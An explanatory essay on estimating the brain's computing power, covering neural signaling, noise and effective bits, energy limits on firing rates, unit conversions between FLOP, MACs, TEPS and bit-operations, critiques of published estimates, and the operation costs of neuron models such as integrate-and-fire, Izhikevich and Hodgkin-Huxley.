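# Converting noisy, analog neural signaling into digital operation counts

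## How neurons signal and how computers represent numbers

Researchers who estimate the computing power of the human brain usually state it in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), the unit engineers use to rate supercomputers. A floating-point operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in a particular digital format. A brain has cells whose voltages vary continuously and connections that often fail to pass a signal on, but no circuit that performs floating-point operations. Any FLOP/s figure for a brain therefore depends on how the estimator converts continuous quantities, random failures and limited precision into digital operations.

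Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asks how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform the tasks that a brain performs. Carlsmith compares the problem to that of a builder who wants a brick bridge and has only a steel one to study. The builder can't work out how many bricks are "equivalent" to the steel bridge until someone specifies what the bricks have to do. Similarly, the question about FLOP/s can have an answer even if neurons don't do arithmetic, but someone has to decide which features of their signaling a digital model must reproduce.

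### One signal, from voltage to voltage

The brain contains roughly 86 billion neurons. Each has a cell body, branching dendrites that receive signals, and an axon that sends them. Pumps in the cell's membrane keep the concentrations of sodium, potassium and other ions different inside and outside, and this difference produces a voltage across the membrane, about −70 millivolts (mV) at rest. The voltage is continuous. It can take any value within its range, and it moves as ions flow through channels, which are proteins that form pores in the membrane. (A single channel is either open or shut. The voltage looks smooth because it reflects the summed current through a great many of them.)

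If the voltage near the start of the axon rises past a threshold, about 15 to 20 mV above rest, channels open and let in sodium, which raises the voltage further and opens more channels. This produces a spike, a pulse of about a millisecond that travels down the axon. Spikes are approximately all-or-nothing, so an input that barely reaches the threshold produces nearly the same pulse as one that exceeds it. The strength of the input is reflected only in when the spike comes and how soon another follows. This timing is continuous and noisy, since chance events in the channels can shift a spike by about a millisecond in a long, thin axon.

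The far end of the axon meets other cells at synapses. An arriving spike lets calcium into the axon terminal, where small sacs called vesicles hold a chemical transmitter. The calcium may cause a vesicle to merge with the membrane and release its transmitter into the gap between the cells. This release is random, and all-or-nothing for each vesicle. The release probability, the chance that an arriving spike makes the synapse release transmitter, ranges from below 0.1 at some synapses to above 0.9 at others, according to a textbook that Carlsmith cites. So a spike can arrive without affecting the receiving cell. A "synaptic event" here means the arrival of one spike at one synapse, whether or not transmitter is released.

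When transmitter is released, it binds to receptors on the receiving neuron and opens channels, which shifts the neuron's voltage slightly up or down. The signal is now continuous again. The shift varies between releases at the same synapse because vesicles hold different amounts of transmitter and the molecules diffuse randomly across the gap. The synaptic weight is the average shift per synaptic event, including failures. The shift spreads along the dendrite to the cell body, combines with thousands of others, and may help push the cell over its threshold.

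Ion channels open and close at random, so the voltage fluctuates even in a cell that receives no input. Vesicle release is also noisy, since a spike sometimes fails to trigger it and a vesicle occasionally empties without a spike. Background input is a less clear-cut kind of noise. A cortical neuron constantly receives input through thousands of synapses, and this input looks random to an observer who follows only one synapse, though much of it may be signal from elsewhere.

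### Integers, floating-point numbers and bit width

A computer stores every number as a string of bits, each 0 or 1. The simplest format is the integer. Eight bits have 2^8 = 256 possible patterns, enough for the whole numbers from 0 to 255. The pattern 00101101, for example, represents 32 + 8 + 4 + 1 = 45. The values are evenly spaced.

Floating-point numbers work like scientific notation, with significant digits multiplied by a power of a base. The number 6.5 is 1.625 × 2^2, and the computer stores the sign, the 1.625 and the exponent 2 in separate groups of bits. The standard 32-bit format has 1 bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 23 for the digits. The exponent lets the format cover a wide range of values, but it also makes their spacing uneven. In the common 16-bit version, neighbouring values just above 1 differ by about 0.001, while those just above 1,024 differ by 1.

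Bit width is the number of bits used to store each number. Suppose a simulation stores a neuron's voltage, which ranges from −70 to −50 mV, as an integer. Four bits give 16 possible values, about 1.3 mV apart, while eight bits give 256, less than 0.1 mV apart. Whether the extra four bits are useful depends on the noise. If the real voltage fluctuates by 1 mV, a difference of 0.1 mV in a single reading is almost impossible to distinguish from noise.

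### Noise and effective bits

Information theory makes that remark exact in one convenient case. Let a signal vary according to a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), and let independent Gaussian noise be added to it. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the power of the signal's variation divided by the power of the noise, where power means variance, the square of the standard deviation. A single reading then carries

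effective bits = 0.5 × log2(1 + SNR)

and the number of levels that the noise leaves distinguishable is

levels = 2^(effective bits).

A voltage signal with a standard deviation of 3.87 mV and noise of 1 mV has an SNR of 15, the ratio of their squares. This gives ½ log2(1 + 15) = 2 effective bits, or 4 levels. Comparing standard deviations gives the same answer, because signal and noise together have a standard deviation of 4 mV, four times that of the noise alone. Each further bit requires the SNR to rise more than fourfold. Going from 2 bits to 3, for example, requires an increase from 15 to 63.

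A program that stores this voltage as a 32-bit number therefore uses about thirty of its bits to record distinctions that the noise has erased. Some of those bits may still be useful, since rounding errors accumulate over a long calculation. The formula also has limits. The four levels measure average information, and anyone sorting single readings into four bins would often pick the wrong one. The formula also fits spike trains poorly, because they are far from Gaussian. Finally, the result is in bits per independent reading, so converting it to a rate requires knowing how many independent readings there are in a second.

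### The reference tally

The usual starting point for a whole-brain estimate is the number of synaptic events per second. Carlsmith puts the number of synapses in a human brain between 1e14 and 1e15 (1e14 is a 1 followed by fourteen zeros), which corresponds to between 1,000 and 10,000 per neuron, and the average firing rate between 0.1 and 1 spike per second, or hertz (Hz). Each spike reaches all the synapses that the axon makes, so the two numbers multiply:

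1e14 synapses × 0.1 Hz = 1e13 synaptic events per second

1e15 synapses × 1 Hz = 1e15 synaptic events per second

On a logarithmic scale, the middle of this range is 1e14 synaptic events per second, which corresponds to either 1e14 synapses at 1 Hz or 1e15 synapses at 0.1 Hz. We call this figure the reference tally, and it is uncertain by a factor of ten either way. Multiplying the number of synapses by the firing rate assumes that neurons that fire often make about as many synapses as those that fire rarely. If they make more, the true count is higher.

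The synapse count is the less uncertain of the two inputs, because estimates of it differ by about a factor of two, while published firing rates differ by a factor of a hundred or more. For the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, *Neuron firing rates in humans*, a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, quotes counts of about 1.5e14 and 1.64e14. Multiplying the typical density of synapses in cortical tissue by the volume of that tissue gives about 3.3e14.

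### Why the firing rates are so low

Older estimates, including two that Carlsmith reviews, used much higher firing rates. In 1989, Ralph Merkle multiplied 1e15 synapses by 10 Hz to get 1e16 operations per second. In 1998, Nick Bostrom assumed 100 Hz, which gives 5e16 signals per second with his neuron and synapse counts. These totals are 100 and 500 times the reference tally. Carlsmith attributes most of the spread among such estimates to the assumed synapse counts and firing rates, since the method is much the same.

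Direct recordings show neurons firing at several hertz or more, but they overrepresent active neurons. AI Impacts cites evidence that around 90% of neurons are so quiet that such experiments would probably miss them, and concludes that many recorded averages are about ten times too high. Dividing by ten lowers the rates recorded in the visual cortex of cats and macaques from 3–18 Hz to 0.3–1.8 Hz. This correction is crude because it applies the same factor to different species and brain regions.

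Energy use provides a separate and better check. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, calculated how much energy a single spike uses in a human cortical neuron, and then how many spikes the cortex has enough energy to produce. He scaled up the rodent figures from Attwell and Laughlin (2001), *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, because human neurons have longer branches and more synapses. His estimate is about 2.4e9 molecules of ATP, which cells use as fuel, per spike. Slightly more than half of this energy goes to the voltage changes that the spike causes in receiving cells, and most of the rest goes to moving the spike along the axon.

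The neocortex takes up enough glucose to make 3.4e21 molecules of ATP per minute. About half of that, 1.7e21, runs the pumps that push sodium and potassium back across the membranes. Of the pumps' share, 1.3e21 keeps neurons and glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) at their resting voltages, which leaves 3.9e20 per minute for spikes. Dividing this by 1.9e10 cortical neurons and by the 2.2e9 ATP that the pumps need per spike shows that the cortex can sustain an average of 0.16 spikes per second per neuron. When Lennie shifted several parameters at once, all in the direction that allows more spikes, the average rose only to 0.94 spikes per second.

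Much higher average firing rates would require implausible amounts of energy. On Lennie's best estimates, an average of 1.8 Hz would make the cortex alone use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and an average of 13 Hz would make it use more than the whole body does. Bostrom's 100 Hz would multiply the cortex's energy consumption by 79. An individual neuron can still fire at 50 Hz for a fifth of a second, but only about 1 neuron in 312 can do so at any moment, with the rest silent.

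Lennie's estimate of 0.16 Hz is sensitive to its inputs, although he writes that no single source of error has a large effect on it. In his supplement, the rate falls to 0.02 Hz if the pumps use 40% of the cortex's energy instead of 50%, and rises to 0.51 Hz if glucose consumption is at the high end of published values. The energy available for spikes is the difference between two large numbers, so modest errors in either change it a lot. The upper limit is much more certain. Even if the cortex used all its ATP for spikes, Lennie's figures would allow only about 1.2 Hz. AI Impacts' *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* (2015) also concludes that an average much above 1 Hz is unlikely.

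Later work has raised the estimate slightly. Attwell and Laughlin had assumed that a spike lets in four times the theoretical minimum of sodium, a value from the squid giant axon. *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum* (Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell, 2012) replaced it with 1.24, a measurement from mammalian cortical neurons. This correction raises Lennie's estimate from 0.16 Hz to roughly 0.22 Hz. Howarth and colleagues assume 4 Hz for rat cortex, which is largely consistent with the lower human estimate because, by Lennie's figures, a human spike uses 3.3 times as much energy as a rat's and human cortex uses glucose at a third of the rate. Magnetic resonance measurements of metabolism in awake human cortex suggest about 1.2 Hz, just above the top of Carlsmith's range.

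AI Impacts extends the cortical estimate to the whole brain by assuming that energy use grows with volume times firing rate, and gets an average of 0.29 Hz, with 1.82 Hz as a high estimate. The assumption is questionable for the cerebellum, where Howarth and colleagues find that more than half of the signaling energy maintains resting voltages and assume an average of 3 Hz for the most numerous cells. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted also preferred averages between 1 and 10 Hz. But he points out that a brain-wide average of 10 Hz would require Lennie to be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude, and nothing in the energy data suggests an error that large. As a rough check on the reference tally, Lennie's figures of 3.3e14 synapses and 0.16 Hz give about 5e13 synaptic events per second for the cortex alone, which is half the tally.

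### From events to operations

Before converting a tally of neural events into FLOP/s, we have to decide which events to count. The reference tally includes spikes that reach a synapse but trigger no neurotransmitter release, which make up half of arriving spikes in Lennie's budget. It leaves out the moments when a synapse receives no spike, although some simulations update every synapse at every time step. It also leaves out electrical synapses, diffusing chemicals and any signaling by glia.

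The estimate also depends on how many operations each event requires. In the simplest model Carlsmith considers, a synaptic event adds the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. This is one addition, so 1e14 events per second become 1e14 FLOP/s. Rahul Sarpeshkar, an engineer whose 2010 estimate Carlsmith discusses, also wanted to reproduce how an event's effect rises and fades over 20 milliseconds, and budgeted 40 FLOP for that alone. At 40 FLOP per event, the total becomes 4e15 FLOP/s.

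The remaining choice is how many bits each operation uses. A standard FLOP works on 32-bit numbers, but Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits would be adequate for a synaptic event. The count stays at 1e14 operations per second with either width, even though a plain 8-bit adder needs only about a quarter of the logic of a 32-bit one.

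## FLOP, multiply-accumulates, synaptic operations and bit-operations

Published estimates of the brain's computing power use at least half a dozen units, often switching between them without a proper conversion. The units represent very different amounts of work. The reference tally of 1e14 synaptic events per second can range from about 1e12 to 6e16, depending on the unit and the conversion.

### What each unit counts

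A 16-bit addition and a 64-bit division each count as one FLOP. The unit also leaves out fetching numbers from memory, which is often the bottleneck. Carlsmith gives the example of Eugene Izhikevich, who didn't have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synaptic weights of his brain simulation, so his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

A multiply-accumulate (MAC) multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running sum. Most of the arithmetic in artificial neural networks consists of MACs, because each artificial neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs. One MAC usually counts as two FLOP, so a chip's rating can differ by a factor of two depending on which unit is used. The running sum needs more bits than the inputs, because the product of two 8-bit numbers can take up 16 bits and a sum of thousands of these products takes up more.

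Integer operations are simpler than FLOP, since integers have no exponent. Older estimates often count instructions instead, in millions per second (MIPS). An instruction may be an addition, a memory fetch or a jump to another part of the program. The roboticist Hans Moravec put the brain at 100 million MIPS, or 1e14 instructions per second. That is about 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which Moravec says is probably too few to simulate an actual neuron (*Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, 1998). His figure is for efficient programs that imitate groups of a thousand neurons.

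A synaptic operation is the processing of one synaptic event, however much arithmetic that takes. Merkle (1989) proposed this unit in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* because neither MIPS nor megaflops seemed quite appropriate for a brain. Its advantage is that the reference tally is 1e14 synaptic operations per second without any further assumption. But comparing that figure with a computer's speed requires deciding how much arithmetic an event takes.

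### Why a spike needs only an addition

Take a neuron with three synapses, whose weights are 0.5, −0.2 and 0.3 mV. Suppose that in one millisecond spikes arrive at the synapses with weights 0.5 and 0.3. A model that multiplies each weight by its input computes

1 × 0.5 + 0 × (−0.2) + 1 × 0.3 = 0.8 mV.

The multiplications are unnecessary here because multiplying a weight by 1 gives the weight and multiplying it by 0 gives 0. A program can add up the weights of the synapses that received a spike, so two synaptic events take two additions. This is why Carlsmith's simplest model needs only one FLOP per event.

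A firing-rate model replaces individual spikes with the average number of spikes per second. If the three inputs fire at 4, 10 and 2 Hz, the total is

4 × 0.5 + 10 × (−0.2) + 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 mV per second.

The rates can take any value, so the program really does have to multiply. It performs three MACs, or six FLOP.

Carlsmith argues that the rate model should still need less than two FLOP per synaptic event, since it takes several spikes to convey a rate. This is true if the neurons fire faster than the program updates. In the example, one update per second would take six FLOP and cover 16 spikes, or about 0.4 FLOP per spike, while 100 updates per second would take 37.5 FLOP per spike. The neurons in the reference tally fire at only 0.1 to 1 Hz on average, so even one update per second would take 2 to 20 FLOP per event.

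### Counting in single bits

A bit-operation is an elementary logic step on single bits. Every digital addition or multiplication consists of such steps, so counting them makes operations of different bit widths comparable.

To add two binary numbers by hand, one works from right to left, and in each column adds two bits and any carry from the column before. Two b-bit numbers have b columns, so the addition takes about b steps. Multiplication takes more. To multiply 5 by 6, or 101 by 110 in binary, one multiplies every digit of 101 by every digit of 110, which makes 3 × 3 = 9 one-bit products. These form three rows, which one shifts into place and adds:

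000 + 1010 + 10100 = 11110, which is 30.

Multiplying two b-bit numbers takes about b² steps, one for each pairing of a bit from the first number with a bit from the second, if forming a one-bit product and adding it to the total counts as a single step. Doubling the width doubles the number of steps in an addition and quadruples the number in a multiplication.

An 8-bit multiplication therefore takes about 64 steps. To multiply two 32-bit floating-point numbers, the processor multiplies their significands, which are each 24 bits wide (23 stored bits and an implied leading 1). This takes 24² = 576 steps, nine times as many as the 8-bit multiplication. The processor also adds the exponents, which takes about eight more steps, and may need to round the result.

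Floating-point addition takes more steps than the rule implies. Before the processor adds two numbers with different exponents, it must shift one significand to line up the digits. A circuit that can shift 24 bits by any distance needs five rounds of 24 one-bit choices, or 120 steps, while the addition itself takes 24. An 8-bit integer addition takes eight steps and needs no alignment.

These rules are better for ratios than for absolute numbers. One column of an addition needs about five logic gates, and chip designers often add more to make the circuit faster. The count also leaves out moving the numbers to and from memory.

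### Traversed edges per second

Traversed edges per second (TEPS) measures communication. The benchmark gives a computer a large network of points joined by lines, or edges, and measures how many edges the computer follows per second as it searches the network. If neurons are the points and synapses are the edges, a spike that arrives at a synapse traverses one edge, so a brain's TEPS is its number of synaptic events per second.

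AI Impacts puts the brain at between 0.18e14 and 6.4e14 TEPS. This is exactly what its ranges for the synapse count (1.8e14 to 3.2e14) and the average firing rate (0.1 to 2 Hz) give when multiplied. To get from TEPS to FLOPS, it uses eight supercomputers that have ratings in both units. Their median is 1.9 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOPS, or about 530 FLOP per edge. Applying this ratio to the brain gives 0.9e16 to 33.7e16 FLOPS. (The mean ratio, 1.7, would raise the result by about 12%.)

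The ratio is similar across the eight machines, but this is weak evidence about brains, because the ratio reflects how much arithmetic capacity engineers build in for a given amount of communication. Following an edge requires hardly any floating-point arithmetic, so the benchmark leaves most of the 530 FLOP unused. AI Impacts states that it has not investigated whether brains have a similar ratio. If one addition per synaptic event is enough, the conversion is too high by a factor of 530.

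The table below restates the reference tally in each unit. The rate-model rows assume one MAC per event, and the 8-bit MAC adds its product to a 16-bit sum.

| Unit | What one synaptic event counts as | Reference tally, per second |
|---|---|---|
| Synaptic operations | 1 operation | 1e14 |
| Traversed edges (TEPS) | 1 edge | 1e14 |
| 8-bit integer operations | 1 addition | 1e14 |
| FLOP, spike model | 1 addition | 1e14 |
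| MACs, rate model | 1 MAC | 1e14 |
| FLOP, rate model | 2 FLOP | 2e14 |
| Bit-operations, 8-bit addition | 8 steps | 8e14 |
| Bit-operations, 8-bit MAC | 64 + 16 = 80 steps | 8e15 |
| Bit-operations, 32-bit floating-point multiplication | 576 steps (significand only) | 5.8e16 |
| FLOP, by AI Impacts' supercomputer ratio | about 530 FLOP | 5.3e16 |

The last two figures, 576 one-bit steps and 530 complete arithmetic operations, are in different units, so they are close only by coincidence.

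### How published estimates mixed the units

In a 1996 passage that Carlsmith quotes, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas multiplied 1e10 neurons by 1e3 synapses each and 10 spikes per second. This gave 1e14 events per second, which happens to equal the reference tally. He counted each event as one bit, then divided by 64 because the largest supercomputers used 64-bit numbers. He got "about one teraflop", or 1e12 FLOP/s (more exactly, 1.6e12).

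The division implies that 64 synaptic events equal one floating-point operation. But 64 bits is the storage size of one number, and one operation on one pair of numbers can't add 64 synaptic weights to the voltages of 64 neurons. At one addition per event, Freitas's inputs give 1e14 FLOP/s.

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, multiplied by the number of bits instead. He assigned 5 bits to each of his 5e16 signals per second and wrote that this "equals" 1e17 operations per second, although the product is actually 2.5e17. The factor of 5 would make sense for bit-operations, because a 5-bit addition takes about five of them. Bostrom, however, compared his total with the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which he rated at 1.5e12 operations per second, and those were operations on full-width numbers. (He did describe 1e17 as close to an upper bound, and thought that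 the true value might be much lower.)

Freitas's method gives 1.6e12 for the reference tally and Bostrom's gives 5e14, a factor of 320 apart, even though both start from the same synaptic events. Bostrom used his estimate to predict when supercomputers would match the brain, assuming that computing power doubles every 12 to 18 months. At that pace, a factor of 320 moves the date by roughly 8 to 12 years.

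Freitas's and Bostrom's estimates are also at the two ends of the range, 1e12 to 1e17, that Carlsmith reports for estimates of this type. Their totals differ by a factor of about 64,000. Different synapse counts and firing rates account for a factor of 500, and different handling of bits, including Bostrom's rounding, accounts for the remaining factor of nearly 130.

Martins, Erlhagen and Freitas (2012), in *Non-Destructive Whole-Brain Monitoring Using Nanorobots*, estimate that tiny robots stationed at every synapse in a human brain would have to record and transmit 5.52e16 bits per second. They estimate that 4.31e15 spikes reach synapses each second, so this is about 12.8 bits per spike. The figure is a data rate for a monitoring system and doesn't determine how much arithmetic a model of the brain would need. It also counts the same information many times, because thousands of robots along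 a single axon would report the same spike. Martins and colleagues acknowledge this redundancy and call their analysis an upper limit.

The same paper lists earlier estimates in a column headed "bits/sec", which also contains figures in FLOPS, synaptic operations and bytes. For several entries, it multiplies FLOPS by 32, the number of bits in a single-precision number. One of these entries comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil's *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, which describes a neural computer that processes 128 million connections per second and calls it 150 million times slower than the brain. That puts the brain at about 2e16 connection computations per second, which the paper lists as 2e16 FLOPS and converts to 6.4e17 bits per second. It similarly lists Moravec's 1e14 instructions per second as 1e14 FLOPS and converts them to 3.2e15 bits per second.

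The highest entry, 3.2e29 bits per second, comes from multiplying 1e28 FLOPS by 32. It refers to a 2006 estimate by Jack Tuszynski of computation in microtubules, which are protein filaments inside cells. Carlsmith lists Tuszynski's estimate as 1e21 FLOP/s. The two reviews' figures therefore differ by a factor of ten million before any conversion to bits, so neither review is a good substitute for the original.

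Merkle was more careful about units until his conclusion. His synapse count gave 1e16 synapse operations per second. He also calculated how far nerve impulses could travel on the brain's energy supply. A jump of one millimetre along an insulated axon uses about 5e-15 joules, so 10 watts could power at most 2e15 jumps per second. Finally, he estimated that the retina performs 1e10 analog additions per second, and scaled this up by the number of nerve cells to get 1e12 to 1e14 for the whole brain. Merkle remarks that an analog addition seems more powerful than a synapse operation, so it isn't surprising that the brain performs fewer of them. Yet he concludes that the brain's raw power is between 1e13 and 1e16 "operations per second", without saying which operations.

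### Is a synaptic event a multiply-accumulate?

Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency*, a post on how close the brain comes to physical limits, treats a synaptic event as one analog multiplication or a few operations (fewer than ten). Cannell accepts that spikes are binary but argues that their timing can encode a value with more than two levels, which synapses can decode by adapting over short periods. On this view, the synapse multiplies the decoded value by its weight. A digital equivalent would have to read a stored weight, perform a low-precision multiply-accumulate and, when the synapse learns, write back a new weight. Cannell estimates that the brain performs 1e14 to 1e15 low- to medium-precision multiply-adds per second.

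Counting a multiplication can also be justified even if every spike counts as 1. The current through an open channel depends on the voltage of the receiving cell, so the same synapse has a larger effect at some moments than at others. A model that includes this effect has to multiply the weight by a changing gain, which the single-addition model omits, and then add the result to the voltage.

In the discussion of *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, Cannell's critics argued that 1e15 synaptic operations per second is not comparable to 1e15 FLOP/s. If a processor performs a million FLOP/s, its user can supply any two million floating-point numbers each second and get back a million products, correct to the stated precision. Nobody can use a synapse this way, because it receives input from only one axon, past activity sets its weight, and its response varies from spike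 to spike. The critics described synaptic events as noisy functions that a MAC approximates over a limited range of inputs. They compared the brain to a container of gas. Simulating the gas might take 1e15 FLOP/s, but this wouldn't mean that the particles were performing 1e15 FLOP/s.

Cannell replied that precise performance specifications matter for a chip because a factory must reproduce it many times, whereas for a brain only the equivalent computational capability matters. As for arbitrary inputs, a chip designed for one fixed calculation can't rearrange its operations either, which makes it more efficient. The critics also doubted that cognition needs all 1e15 operations, since researchers can remove many connections from a trained artificial network without changing its behaviour much. Cannell considers this a question about software. A graphics processor's FLOP/s rating stays the same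 even if most of its operations are multiplications by zero or nearly zero.

The critics are right that a tally of synaptic events is not a performance rating, and that comparing it directly with a processor's FLOP/s is misleading. Their argument is much weaker against Carlsmith's question of how many FLOP/s would be enough, because a MAC then only has to reproduce what the synapse contributes to the task. The gas example is compatible with this, since 1e15 FLOP/s would still be enough to simulate the gas. The choice between an addition and a MAC changes the estimate by a factor of 2 in FLOP, but a factor of 10 in bit-operations at 8-bit precision.

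## Turning continuous membrane voltage into time steps

A synaptic event shifts the receiving neuron's voltage, but the voltage also changes between events because charge leaks through the membrane. A digital model has to compute this continuous change in time steps, and a count of synaptic events leaves out the arithmetic this requires.

### One neuron, one step

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is the simplest spiking model in wide use. It has one equation:

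τ dV/dt = R·I − V

Here V is the voltage above rest, I is the input current and R is the membrane's resistance. Without input, V decays to 37% of its starting value after one membrane time constant τ, typically 10 to 20 ms. When V reaches a threshold, the model registers a spike and resets V to zero.

Euler's method turns this equation into steps of length h by treating the slope as constant during each step:

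V_next = V + (h/τ) × (R·I − V)

The program computes h/τ once, in advance. Each step then takes four FLOP (two multiplications, a subtraction and an addition), plus a comparison with the threshold.

Suppose τ is 20 ms, the threshold is 20 mV, and a constant current makes R·I equal to 25 mV. With 1 ms steps, the voltage goes from 0 to 1.25 mV and then to 2.44 mV. The exact values are slightly lower, 1.22 and 2.38 mV, because the true slope falls as the voltage rises. The exact solution reaches the threshold after 32.19 ms, but the program registers a spike after 32 ms. This 0.19 ms error recurs with every spike, so after 100 spikes the program is 19 ms early. Steps of 0.1 ms reduce the accumulated error to about 1 ms but increase the computation from 4 to 40 FLOP per simulated millisecond. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the same range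 for this model.

For this particular equation there is a better formula at the same price. If the current stays constant during a step, the exact solution is

V_next = R·I + (V − R·I) × e^(−h/τ).

The exponential is a fixed number that the program computes once, so a step still takes four FLOP. The leak then causes no error at any step length. The remaining error comes from input that changes within a step and from spikes that fall between two steps.

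### How short the steps must be

With Euler's method, the step must be a small fraction of the fastest time constant in the model. A step of 1 ms is adequate for a membrane that takes 20 ms to decay, but far too long for a model that traces the shape of each millisecond-long spike.

Network simulations can need much smaller time steps than the variability of real spikes suggests. The timing of a real spike can vary by about a millisecond, so computing it to a hundredth of that might seem unnecessary. Hansel, Mato and colleagues (1998), in *On Numerical Simulations of Integrate-and-Fire Neural Networks*, studied how large networks of integrate-and-fire neurons fall into synchrony. They found that Euler's method needs very small steps to reproduce the synchrony correctly, and so does a second-order Runge-Kutta method, which evaluates the slope twice per step to follow curves better.

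The cause is the grid of time steps. If two neurons reach the threshold 0.02 ms apart but within the same step, the program gives both spikes the same time, so their effects reach other neurons together. NEST's *Artificial synchrony in discrete-time simulations*, a tutorial for a widely used simulator of spiking networks, rebuilds one of the networks from the 1998 paper. It has 128 neurons, each of which excites all the others and receives a constant current that would make it fire about 49 times per second on its own. One version restricts spikes to a grid of 1/32 ms, while the other interpolates the time at which each neuron crosses the threshold. The tutorial measures synchrony by dividing the variance of the average voltage by the average variance of the individual voltages, which gives 1 if all the voltages move together and close to 0 if they move independently. Even with steps this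 short, the grid can produce synchrony that does not follow from the equations.

This network is close to a worst case, because its neurons are identical, all its connections are excitatory and it contains no noise. In a brain, timing noise of up to a millisecond would probably hide differences of 0.02 ms. Shortening the steps also takes a lot more computation. *Efficient and Accurate Time-Stepping Schemes for Integrate-and-Fire Neuronal Networks* (Shelley and Tao, 2001) describes a method that interpolates the time of each threshold crossing and then recalculates the voltage after the reset from that time. A fourth-order version achieved six-digit accuracy with 0.5 ms steps. A standard fourth-order method evaluates the slope four times per step, so this comes to eight evaluations per millisecond, compared with ten for Euler's method with 0.1 ms steps.

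### What richer neuron models cost

The integrate-and-fire neuron can't fire in bursts, adapt to a steady input or delay its spike when the input is weak. In *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?*, Izhikevich (2004) listed 20 such behaviours of real neurons, compared how many of them different neuron models can produce, and counted the operations each model needs. He assumed Euler's method, with a time step that gives reasonable accuracy for each model.

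| Model | Step | FLOP per step | FLOP per simulated ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 1 ms | 4, plus a comparison | 4 |
| Quadratic integrate-and-fire | 1 ms | 7 | 7 |
| Integrate-and-fire with adaptation | 1 ms | 10 | 10 |
| Izhikevich's own model | 1 ms | 13 | 13 |
| FitzHugh–Nagumo | 0.25 ms | 18 | 72 |
| Wilson | 0.25 ms | 45 | 180 |
| Morris–Lecar | 0.1 ms | 60 | 600 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 0.1 ms | 120 | 1,200 |

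The most expensive model in the table is also the most physical. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley derived it from measurements on the squid giant axon, and it computes the currents that flow through the sodium and potassium channels:

C dV/dt = I − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_L (V − E_L)

C is the membrane's capacitance. Each g is the largest conductance that one type of channel can provide, and each E is the voltage at which the current through that channel stops. The variables n, m and h describe how far the channels have opened. Each has its own equation with two rates, and each rate is an exponential function of the voltage. Izhikevich counts each exponential as ten operations, so the six exponentials account for half of the 120 FLOP in a step.

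Izhikevich's own model replaces the channels with a quadratic equation for the voltage and one extra variable, u, for recovery after a spike:

dv/dt = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I

du/dt = a(bv − u)

When v reaches 30 mV, the program resets it and increases u. With suitable values for its four parameters, the model can produce each of the 20 behaviours, though not all at once. Izhikevich recommended it for large simulations and thought modellers should avoid the plain integrate-and-fire neuron.

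Hodgkin–Huxley takes 1,200 FLOP to Izhikevich's 13 because it uses 9 times as many operations per step and its steps are 10 times shorter. The comparison therefore depends on whether a 1 ms step is short enough for Izhikevich's model to be accurate. Skocik and Long tested this in *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models* by finding the step sizes at which each model reproduces regular spiking accurately, using three numerical methods. They agree that the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron requires the least computation, but conclude that Izhikevich's model and Hodgkin–Huxley require about the same amount.

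Valadez-Godínez, Sossa and Santiago-Montero (2017), in *How the Accuracy and Computational Cost of Spiking Neuron Simulation are Affected*, explain why the simpler equations lose their advantage. Every artificial reset adds an error, because the program detects the threshold crossing slightly late. The integrate-and-fire neuron has one error per spike, and Izhikevich's model has two, one in each variable. Hodgkin–Huxley has none of these errors, since its spikes rise and fall according to the equations. In one example, the models fired at 70 Hz, and the test simulation used Euler steps of 0.05 ms. After one second, Izhikevich's model lagged so far that its second-to-last spike almost coincided with the last spike of the reference simulation, while the lag in Hodgkin–Huxley was negligible.

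Later operation counts take these criticisms into account. Zanichelli and colleagues put Izhikevich's model at 10 to 40 FLOP per millisecond if run coarsely, and at hundreds or thousands for higher accuracy. Their estimate for Hodgkin–Huxley is a few hundred to well over a thousand. The figure of 13 is therefore a minimum for rough work. It's less clear that a brain model needs the accuracy that the critics tested for. Valadez-Godínez and colleagues drove single neurons with constant currents at 70 to 120 Hz, which causes many resets, and nothing corrects an early or late spike. The average neuron in a brain fires at around 1 Hz, and its irregular input tends to determine when it fires, which should keep small errors from building up. Both groups also measured accuracy against each model's own equations, but even a perfect solution of a simplified equation only approximates a neuron.

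The choice of model has a larger effect than any of these refinements. *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018) estimates computing needs in two ways. The first multiplies 1,000 synapses per neuron by a firing rate of 10 Hz, which gives 10,000 operations per second per neuron. According to the paper, this is adequate for integrate-and-fire neurons, but such neurons are almost certainly too simple to be realistic. The second uses Izhikevich's figure for the Hodgkin–Huxley model, 1.2e6 FLOP/s per neuron, which is 120 times as much.

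### A neuron that takes ten million FLOP per millisecond

All the models so far treat the neuron as a single point with one voltage. Real dendrites have different voltages in different places, and some of their channels amplify local input. A multi-compartment model divides the neuron into connected segments, each with its own equations. It can have thousands of segments, although Zanichelli and colleagues report a view that two to five are often enough to capture how the dendrites and the cell body interact. At the Hodgkin–Huxley rate, two to five segments would take 2,400 to 6,000 FLOP per millisecond.

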